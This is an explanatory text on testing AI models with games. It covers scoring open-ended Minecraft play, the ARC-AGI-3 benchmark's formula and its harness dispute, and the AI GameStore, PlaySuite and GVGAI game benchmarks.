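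### Choosing a score for open-ended play

Killing the Ender Dragon is a clear test result, but a player who ignores the dragon and builds a city may be doing something harder. If testers count only dragon kills, they reduce an open-ended game to an ordinary one with a fixed goal and many steps.

Partial credit is hard to assign even for progress toward the dragon. When the Gemini team opened the portal to the End, it had completed seven of the eight steps above (88%) but used 49% of the time it would need to finish. VideoGameBench avoids this problem by weighting progress by the length of a human walkthrough. That is harder to do in Minecraft because people take different routes through different worlds.

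Goals that the game doesn't score are harder still. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, reports that teams of 50 agents failed at this goal after falling into "paralyzing bureaucracy". According to ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet report, researchers from the startup investor Y Combinator ran 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents for three hours. The agents formed hierarchies, gave one another titles such as "sole fertilizer operator" and asked permission for trivial actions. After the first deaths, they preferred to huddle in shelters, even though dead players come back to life. They never established a sustainable food supply.

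"Failed" seems a fair verdict on a civilization without food. If the agents had had enough food, the verdict would have depended on what the judges valued, such as buildings, trade or the number of agents with something useful to do. The Gemini team divided its work within minutes and took enormous risks. It differed from the 50 agents in model, size and goal, so we can't tell which of these explains the different outcome. The goal of killing a dragon at least makes it easy for a team to see when it isn't making progress.

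One solution is to break open-ended play into many small tasks. *MCU* has 3,452 of them, in areas such as combat, building, trading and animal care, and testers can combine them into new ones. Pairs alone would give almost six million combinations, far too many for a developer to prepare for. *MCU*'s automatic scoring has 91.5% agreement with human ratings. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a bias toward a certain style of play would not, and developers could train their models to play in that style.

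The small tasks also leave out the most open-ended part, which is deciding what to do. MCU's creators give an older benchmark's task, to design and build a transportation system for a city, as an example of something extremely hard even for people. No checklist covers every good answer to it. For such tasks, human judges can watch two players' results and pick the better one. In the Elo system, which chess players use, each player has a rating R, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

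1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 rating points means that judges should prefer the higher-rated player's work about 76% of the time. These ratings don't require a definition of a good railway, and they can include human players. But they only compare players with each other, so the top-rated player may still have built a terrible railway.

KradleBench, from November 2026, covers five kinds of Minecraft task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but a human expert had a large lead in combat, perhaps partly because late reactions are harmful in a fight. Fights also vary a lot between attempts, so measuring such a lead well takes several people and many runs. As in Realtime-Bench, the overall ranking depends on how much each kind of task counts.

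## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

Portal, Pokémon, Zork and Minecraft all have guides online, so a model that plays them well may be using what it has read. For its ARC-AGI-3 test, the ARC Prize Foundation opened a small game studio and created 135 new puzzle games. Players get no rules and no stated goal, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people playing for the first time. The best models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another.

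### What the player sees and can do

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

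People see the grid as a picture, but models receive it as text and have to work out the shapes from 4,096 symbols. Because they aren't given screenshots, they can't misread blurry ones, as models did in Doom II and Zelda.

The designers wanted games that require no education or cultural knowledge. Players have to know a little geometry and physics, and understand that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green never means "go". To check that two games were different enough, the studio looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The studio also tested each game with a million random moves, which were not supposed to complete any level after the first.

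The Foundation published 25 of the games. It tests companies' models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for an offline competition. The 110 unpublished games are harder than the public ones, and most of their rules are different, so practice on the public games should help less.

A model gets almost no guidance. Its prompt contains only the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for sending a move.

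### How cd82 works

In one public game, cd82, the player controls a bucket. One key turns it, another applies paint, and a pattern at the top left of the screen shows what the result should look like. To match the pattern, the player has to turn the bucket to the right position before applying paint. A new player has to work all of this out by pressing keys and guessing that the pattern is the target. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

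ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket and which applied paint by its sixth move. It never connected either key with the target, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.5 interpreted the game as one about sand, or one about flooding a board with color.

The same mistakes recurred across 160 recordings of the two models. They identified what a key did but not its purpose in the game, and they mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. They could also complete a level without understanding it. In another public game, ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and the model never completed it.

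### The scoring formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rules. The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking is free. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. (The technical report prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

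The Foundation squares the ratio to penalize players who try everything until something works. Without the square, a model that took twice as many moves as people would still get half the credit.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

with zero for every level the model doesn't complete. E also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so great speed on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The overall score is the average over all games.

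The weights of the six levels in cd82 add up to 21. A model that matches the human baseline on the first five levels and fails the sixth gets 15/21, or 71%. A model that completes all six levels but takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. So a score of 25% doesn't mean a model finished a quarter of the games.

Opus 4.7, for example, scored 2.04% on ka59, a game with seven levels whose weights add up to 28. The first level can therefore normally contribute at most 3.6%. The model got a little over half of that for its 37 moves, which implies a human baseline of about 28 moves.

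To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. In an official test, the model that took 100 moves in the example would be stopped after 50 and score zero instead of 1%.

### The April 2026 changes

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the baseline for each level came from the second-best human player, and scores on each level were capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the Foundation changed both rules in April.

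The Foundation changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median person among those who completed the level, because the second-best person could have been lucky. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice that could rule out the shortest solution, and they couldn't know in advance which option was better. If an even number of people completed a level, the slower of the two in the middle sets the baseline.

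The old limit also kept a player's score below 100% if they were slower than the baseline on just one level, however fast they were on the others. With a limit of 115%, a fast level can make up for a slow one. Consider a player of cd82 who scores only 10% on the first level, matches the baseline on the next four and is very fast on the sixth. This player would score 95.7% under the old rules and 100% under the new ones.

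Since April, a system has been able to score 100% on a game despite falling short of the baseline on one or two levels. ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, which is no longer quite accurate.

The changes raised scores by about half a point. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from the 0.25% reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* to 0.50% in the April technical report. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which the new rules can't have caused, since both can only raise a score. On levels that only two or three people completed, which are some of the hardest, the new baseline is the same as the old one because the second-best person is also the median.

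### "100% solvable by humans"

The Foundation tested people in person in San Francisco. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, though the technical report gives 486. They were members of the public of varied ages, jobs and education levels. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game a person finished. People had one attempt at each game, with a reminder to wrap up after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30.

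ARC Prize's central claim is that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans". The evidence is that at least two people finished every game, usually out of about ten who tried. These are the results for six of the public games:

| Game | Levels | People who tried | People who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
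| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |

Across the 25 public games, which are the easier ones in the collection, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only ten of the games were finished by at least half of their players. The claim that people can solve every game is therefore true in the sense that somebody can solve each one, but it does not mean that an ordinary person can solve all of them, or even most.

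Two successes in ten is also a low bar. If only one person in ten could solve a certain game, a group of ten would still include at least two solvers with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

The studio tested 414 candidate games, so a few very hard ones may have got in by luck.

The share of people who finished a game probably understates what people can do. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished it, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels. Half of all failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit, perhaps because they could earn $5 more easily by switching to a new game.

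The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. Martínez's comparison of GPT-4 with people who had passed the bar exam was also demanding because it left out those who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published recordings that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so charts that put "human" at 100% show the score of a good player rather than an average one.

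### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The next table gives scores on the semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every model. The last column gives the score from ARC Prize's *Results* if it is higher than the Standard score or the only score available. *Results* lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Most of the Standard scores from October onwards come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on results that the Foundation released on December 4.

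| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

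The best models have saturated the test, but some others score much lower. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October.

ARC-AGI-3 also separates models that score similarly on older puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's previous tests, the player sees a few pairs of grids and has to find the rule that turns one into the other. The player can't explore, so in that respect these tests are more like exams. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small 2.6%. Part of this gap may come from the harness, but probably not all of it.

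ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more actions than people. Instead, once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people or better.

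People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. The score is based on the number of moves, not on money, time or computing power.

### What each harness kept between moves

Before making a move, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought that the tester can't see, then a short visible reply. The harnesses differ in which parts of this text they keep for the next move.

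The Standard harness carries the model's visible reply forward but discards its private reasoning. If a model works out that one key turns the bucket, it will know this on its next move only if it wrote it in the reply. OpenAI adds that, at least in July, the harness also cut off the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids, and a game can easily take more moves than that.

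The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer offers to all its customers. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it also uses what OpenAI calls compaction, which replaces older material with a summary instead of deleting it. The harness doesn't include any information about the games.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

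| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

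Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but made a very large difference with the Standard harness. But with that harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, probably because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The bottom row also suggests that keeping private reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If "none" really means no private reasoning, there was none to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must have come from better handling of the long conversation.

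Astra coped with the Standard harness by writing very compact notes in its own shorthand. In a game about adjustable colored parts, one plan it wrote was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another note, it recorded which coordinates to click to operate each part. With notes like these, it scored 62.7% in games where earlier models had scored almost nothing.

### OpenAI's complaint

The Foundation originally wanted to publish only scores from one simple setup without tools. It argues in its technical report that an AGI shouldn't need help that people have designed for a particular task, since ordinary people can play the games without preparation. Scores from a harness made for these games would partly reflect the intelligence of its designers.

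A team at Duke University built a harness for three public games, and the Foundation then tested it on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of tr87 without the harness and 97.1% with it, but 0% on bp35 with or without it. The report concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and that the input format was not what held models back.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the report, the three target games were ls20, ft09 and vc33, not tr87, so the 97.1% may itself show a harness carrying over. The failure was on bp35, which only two of 14 people finished.

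OpenAI published its own objection on July 29. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, but had scored 7.8% on puzzles that people solve in a few minutes. OpenAI traced much of the problem to the harness, which made the model work out the game again on every move. With private reasoning kept and compaction turned on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI says its models are trained to work with these settings, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them.

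The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's score is from the public games, while Anthropic's is from the harder semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5.

Chollet replied that a harness is not allowed if it was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons are less fair when each company's model runs with different settings, but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. From September, ARC Prize published both kinds of score, and its own test of GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games confirmed the effect.

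OpenAI had the better argument about what the low scores meant. The people in San Francisco had no notepad, but they kept their thoughts from one move to the next. A test that erases a model's thoughts after each move measures both how well the model learns and how well it writes notes to itself. The Provider Adapter score is the better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the model has its normal memory and gets no hints.

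The Standard score is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and it gives a different ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, though GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter. Even GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, on harder games, was higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person.

### Harnesses built for the games

Outside teams have done much more than keep a model's thoughts. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, a harness that makes the model work somewhat like a physicist. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and writes the rules of the game as a program. It checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, corrects the program, and then uses it to plan moves without making mistakes in the real game.

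In cd82, for instance, such a program might represent the bucket's position and predict which cells will change color after the next dip. A wrong prediction would reveal the faulty rule before the model uses it in a plan. Opus 4.7 had no such check in ka59 and carried its mistaken idea about teleporting into the next level.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% on them with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99%. The Schema scores are somewhat generous, because when the score on a game was below 80, the team reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

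ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems. Tycho scored 100% for $2,986, Retrodict 99.9% for $654, and baseline1 99.0% for $400. All three test their ideas about the rules against the recorded history of the game. DreamTeam, a team of six agents, cost more than any of these, at $18,000, but scored only 38.1%.

NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists AVO among the systems with near-maximum scores on the public games. If the two scores came from these different sets, part of the improvement came from the public games being easier.

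Scores on the public games are weak evidence because anyone can study those games while building a harness. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of them by replaying moves that people had made.

### The offline competition

The ARC Prize 2026 competition is a stricter test of whether a harness can handle new games. The games are unpublished, and entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so teams have to use open models instead of the leading commercial ones.

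Progress was fast here too. Prime Agent, a harness, does extremely well on the public games with commercial models. But according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, early attempts to combine it with an open model scored between 0.00 and 0.27. The agent kept restarting levels without finding the goal. A good harness evidently doesn't help much if the model is too weak for it or doesn't suit it.

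By the end of June, the leading entry was "The Duck" from Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize, it uses a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, using a heavily compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files, so it still has them after older messages have disappeared. Recording rejected ideas should help prevent the kind of circling that delayed Claude for weeks in Pokémon. Frieder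 attributes the result to many small improvements in design and training.

Scores above 70% on unpublished games show that a harness built for this type of game can work on games its designers have never seen, contrary to what the technical report concluded in the spring. They don't show that the same system could handle a different type of task, because the designers knew that every game would have a grid, a few keys and a series of levels, and prepared for that.

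Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and colleagues also used this approach in the paper that the judges ranked first in the competition. Their system gives a model its complete history in a game and lets the model search that history with code.

### Why 100% is not AGI

ARC Prize said in September that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The games are small and have a fixed format. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. The real world is much messier, and many human tasks have no definite end.

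The Foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, not only those that puzzle games require. A system that meets this definition will score well on ARC-AGI-3, but a high-scoring system may still fail to learn other skills. A very low score is therefore strong evidence against AGI, provided the harness is fair, while a very high score is only weak evidence for it.

Chollet's definition takes practice into account, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games the models practiced on, which is another reason for caution. The Foundation released its first preview games in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, so developers had time to generate large numbers of imitations. The technical report suggests that something like this may have happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Those puzzles use numbers to represent colors.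 When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned colors.

The unpublished games reduce this problem because their rules are different. But a model that has practiced on a million small grid games may have learned how to approach such games in general, for example by trying every key once and looking for a target in the corner. That would be a real skill, but narrower than a general ability to learn. The scores can't show how much of the improvement comes from this narrower skill.

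The technical report calls the gap between AI and people a moving target that requires new tests as models improve. This is reasonable as long as each new test contains tasks that people can do and models can't. Skeptics may feel that the Foundation will always find a new reason to deny that AGI has arrived, but by its own definition it would have little ground to do so if it could no longer find such tasks.

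Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than those in ARC-AGI-3, where software can detect when a player completes a level and count the moves. Judging whether an idea is new and good usually takes an expert. The human baseline may also be a problem, since most people rarely invent anything in a 90-minute session.

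## Large samples of games: AI GameStore and PlaySuite

All the games in ARC-AGI-3 share one format, which makes them easier to prepare for than a mix of racing games, shooters and card games. Two benchmarks from 2026 offer this variety. AI GameStore has 100 short games modeled on popular ones, and PlaySuite has 5,734 games by independent developers. Models did badly on both, but neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

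### From one game to all games

Skill at chess may be weak evidence of any other ability. Researchers have long hoped to get around this by testing a system on many games. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), by Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, points out that combining the results into a single score requires a weight for each game. Ideally the test would include every task that can be defined and run in practice. Using a smaller set introduces bias, and so does the choice of weights.

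Ying and colleagues, who built AI GameStore, propose weighting games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on, and call the result the "Multiverse of Human Games". Most games a computer could generate at random get almost no weight, because nobody would want to play them. Their test of human-like general intelligence is whether a machine can learn a representative sample of this multiverse as well as a typical person given the same playing time.

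They argue that people and other animals learn through play, and that people invent games to practice for the problems they expect to face. For example, strategy games involve planning against rivals, and role-playing games involve getting along with others. No single game covers all these problems, but a fair sample of games could support conclusions about games outside it, much as a poll of 1,000 voters supports conclusions about a whole country.

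The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from games to everything else people do. People play games because they enjoy them, so even a perfect sample of games would underrepresent tedious work such as checking invoices. Some important abilities may also never have been made into a good game. And the sample came from app stores, so it may not represent all games.

### How AI GameStore builds its games

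Ying and colleagues took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, for 7,500 entries. Many games must be on several countries' lists, so the number of different titles is probably much smaller. The researchers also took 500 independent games from Steam, a PC game store.

To be considered, a game needed at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each game took only a few minutes to play, had a measurable score, could work as a simple JavaScript program and could be played without the kind of special knowledge poker requires. This left 100 games.

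Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description of the original. It also wrote scripts that tried different actions, and fixed the bugs these scripts found. One of the researchers then played the game and typed complaints, and the model changed the code until the game worked well. This took 4.7 rounds of feedback on average, and each game took about half an hour to make.

Rewriting the games avoids copyright problems and makes contamination less likely, because guides to the originals don't describe the new levels. The team published ten games and kept the other 90 private. To check that the copies resembled the originals, they had 25 people play the published games and watch clips of the originals and of unrelated games. On a scale from 0 to 100, the players rated the similarity of the game mechanics at 86 for the originals and 17 for the unrelated games.

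Three of the researchers rated every game from 0 to 5 on seven mental demands: visual processing, coordination, memory, planning, physical reasoning, social reasoning and working out hidden rules. For coordination, Solitaire rates a 0 and a game like Flappy Bird, in which the player has to time each flap to get through a gap, rates a 3.

### Two minutes per game

The human players were 106 people recruited online. Each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes apiece, so the human median for a game comes from only about ten or eleven people.

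Seven models played every game three times. A harness paused the game after each second of play and sent the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and the model's own notes. The model then chose its key presses for the next second, in five steps of 0.2 seconds. A full game lasted 120 of these turns.

In February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.5% of the human median (8.26% in a table in the same paper). The differences between the top six models were not statistically significant. On 30% to 40% of the games, models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they scored between 10% and 30%, though they beat the median person on a few easy games. They also took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

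Slow reactions can't explain most of the gap. When Ying and colleagues counted only games that need little coordination, such as puzzles, the scores hardly changed. In a game about sorting colored liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one color onto another, which the rules don't allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a version of Angry Birds, the model often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the target.

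### What 8.5% means

A score of 8.5% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 typically got 8.5% as many points as a person. Ying and colleagues first convert the raw score on each game to

x = clip(100 × raw score / human median, 1, 10,000)

where "clip" raises anything below 1 to 1 and lowers anything above 10,000 to 10,000. Unlike the human-normalized score for Atari games, this formula doesn't subtract what random play would earn. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 100 results:

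G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀₀)^(1/100)

Suppose a model scores 30 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35. Its ordinary mean is about 20, but its geometric mean is 30^0.65 × 1^0.35, or about 9. The next table shows how both means change with different kinds of improvement.

| Score on 65 games | Score on 35 games | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 19.9 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 2 | 20.2 | 11.6 |
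| 60 | 1 | 39.4 | 14.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so going from 1 to 2 on a game helps as much as going from 30 to 60. It therefore favors a model that makes some progress on every game, which suits a test of generality. It also limits the effect of a single very high score. If the model in the first row scored 10,000 on one of its better games, its ordinary mean would rise to about 120, but its geometric mean would rise only to 9.7.

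The drawback is that the result depends on the floor the testers choose. They need a floor because a single zero would make the whole product zero, but it has no natural value. If the model in the first row had actually scored zero on the 35 games, a floor of 0.1 would give it a geometric mean of 4.1, and a floor of 5 would give it 16. So the 8.5% figure is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but it is a rough measure of how far they are from people.

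The human score of 100 also isn't any particular person's score. Someone who matched the median on 90 games but made no progress on the other ten would score 63.

### What the 100 games leave out

Popular games are a narrow sample of all games, and the filters narrowed the sample further. Games had to make sense within minutes, which removed long stories and slow strategy games. The charts show what people with smartphones played in 15 countries at one moment, which depends on fashion and advertising as well as on what people find worth learning. They leave out playground games and charades. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their games cover only a limited part of the "Multiverse", mostly casual digital games.

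Their own ratings show how uneven the sample is. The last column gives the models' average score on each group of games, where the human median is 100. It leaves out two of the 100 games.

| Main demand of the game | Games | Models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 39 | 8.3 |
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Working out hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
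| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0 | – |
| No single main demand | 30 | 4.7 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with memory, planning and hidden rules. That fits the results from Pokémon and the early ARC-AGI-3 tests, but the evidence from AI GameStore is limited. The average memory rating is 0.2 out of 5, so if the ratings are whole numbers, at most 20 of the 100 games need any memory. Models would probably have scored even lower on a sample with more long games.

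In a test of how much the harness matters, Claude Opus 4.6 played the ten public games inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and scored 12.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 on the same games with the normal harness. Because both the model and the harness changed, the test can't show how much each affected the score.

### PlaySuite and its video judge

PlaySuite, from October 2026, is less selective. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) collected 5,630 games from itch.io, a website where independent developers publish their work, and 104 from PyWeek, a contest for games written in Python. A game needed only five ratings and an average above 3 out of 5. Few of these games are famous, so a model's training data should rarely include detailed walkthroughs of them.

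The model receives the screen image and the game's title, genre and any instructions from the developer. It plays with a keyboard and mouse, and if the instructions don't give the controls, it has to find them by trial and error. The game pauses while the model computes its next action.

With thousands of games, nobody could write a scoring program for each one, and many games don't have a score. Varghese and colleagues therefore use another AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a judge. It watches a video of the run at one frame per second and lists events such as a higher score or a new area, with the time of each. A fixed rule converts the list into a level:

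- 0: no sign that the player controlled the game
- 1: at least two different interactions
- 2: a new area or a higher score
- 3: both of these, or an intermediate goal
- 4: visible proof that the player finished the game

To check the judge, six people rated 60 of the videos. The judge was within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, while two humans were within one level of each other in 93.0%. This is a lenient measure, because when most runs are at level 0, 1 or 2, a judge that gave every video a 1 would also nearly always be within one level. Krippendorff's alpha is stricter. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it was 0.62 among the six people and 0.61 with the judge included. So the judge is about as reliable as one more human rater, though human raters don't agree very well about these videos.

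Random errors by the judge have little effect on an average over thousands of games, but a systematic error would matter more. For instance, a judge that is given one frame per second could miss brief events and underrate fast games.

### Little progress in most games

Varghese and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most are small. Without a record of its earlier moves, Qwen3-Omni did best, with an average level of 0.84 on the itch.io games. It reached level 2 or higher in 19.5% of runs. In the rest, it neither raised its score nor reached a new area. On the PyWeek games, it reached level 2 in 37.0% of runs.

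Models made the most progress in simulation and strategy games and the least in puzzles and adventures. In the game Goob, Gemma 3 mentioned the instruction to use the arrow keys but then kept pressing "d", although nothing happened.

Showing models their last three screens and actions lowered the average result, and showing them ten lowered it further, but the effect varied widely between models. With three past steps, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.82 to 0.41 on the itch.io games, while Gemma 4 26B rose from 0.71 to 1.02, the best result of any model.

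PlaySuite doesn't measure reaction speed, because the game stops during each decision. Models normally acted about once every three seconds of game time. When they could act three times per second in the PyWeek games, their average rose only from 0.86 to 0.93, so the slow rate wasn't their main problem. Varghese and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination, since the games and much of their source code are public. Adding new releases would reduce this risk but not remove it.

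The benchmark is large enough to test how many games are needed to rank models. Varghese and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the itch.io games and compared each sample's ranking of the 14 models with the full ranking.

| Games in the sample | Typical correlation with the full ranking | Samples with the right model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 49% |
| 200 | 0.94 | 55.5% |
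| 500 | 0.97 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 87.5% |

A few hundred games are enough to tell good models from bad ones, but even with 2,000 the wrong model sometimes came first, partly because the top two were only 0.02 levels apart. AI GameStore's 100 games therefore look adequate for showing a large gap between models and people, but far too few for ranking the leading models. A larger sample doesn't correct a biased one, so results from even 5,000 hobby games on a website may not hold for other kinds of games.

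### Togelius and the unseen game

Julian Togelius, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on games and intelligence, has advocated tests of this kind for over a decade. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he argues that progress on one game doesn't necessarily help AI in general. Testing on all the Atari games doesn't solve this problem, because researchers know the games in advance and can adjust their systems to them. He and his colleagues therefore designed the General Video Game Playing Competition, which tested programs on games their developers had not seen.

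The software behind it, General Video Game AI, describes each game in a short text that lists its objects and rules. For example, a rule might make a key disappear when the player touches it and give the player the key. Testers can make a new game by editing a few lines. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) describes a later version of the contest in which programs had to learn a new game quickly, without training on it first. Most successful programs for these games learned little and instead used a simulator to try out many possible futures and pick a promising move.

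In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), Li, Lin, Togelius and colleagues tested language models on the same games. The models received the rules in plain English and the screen as a grid of text characters, but had no simulator and no memory of earlier moves. GPT-4o mini won only 10% of its attempts across 118 games. In an NYU Tandon interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of language models, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

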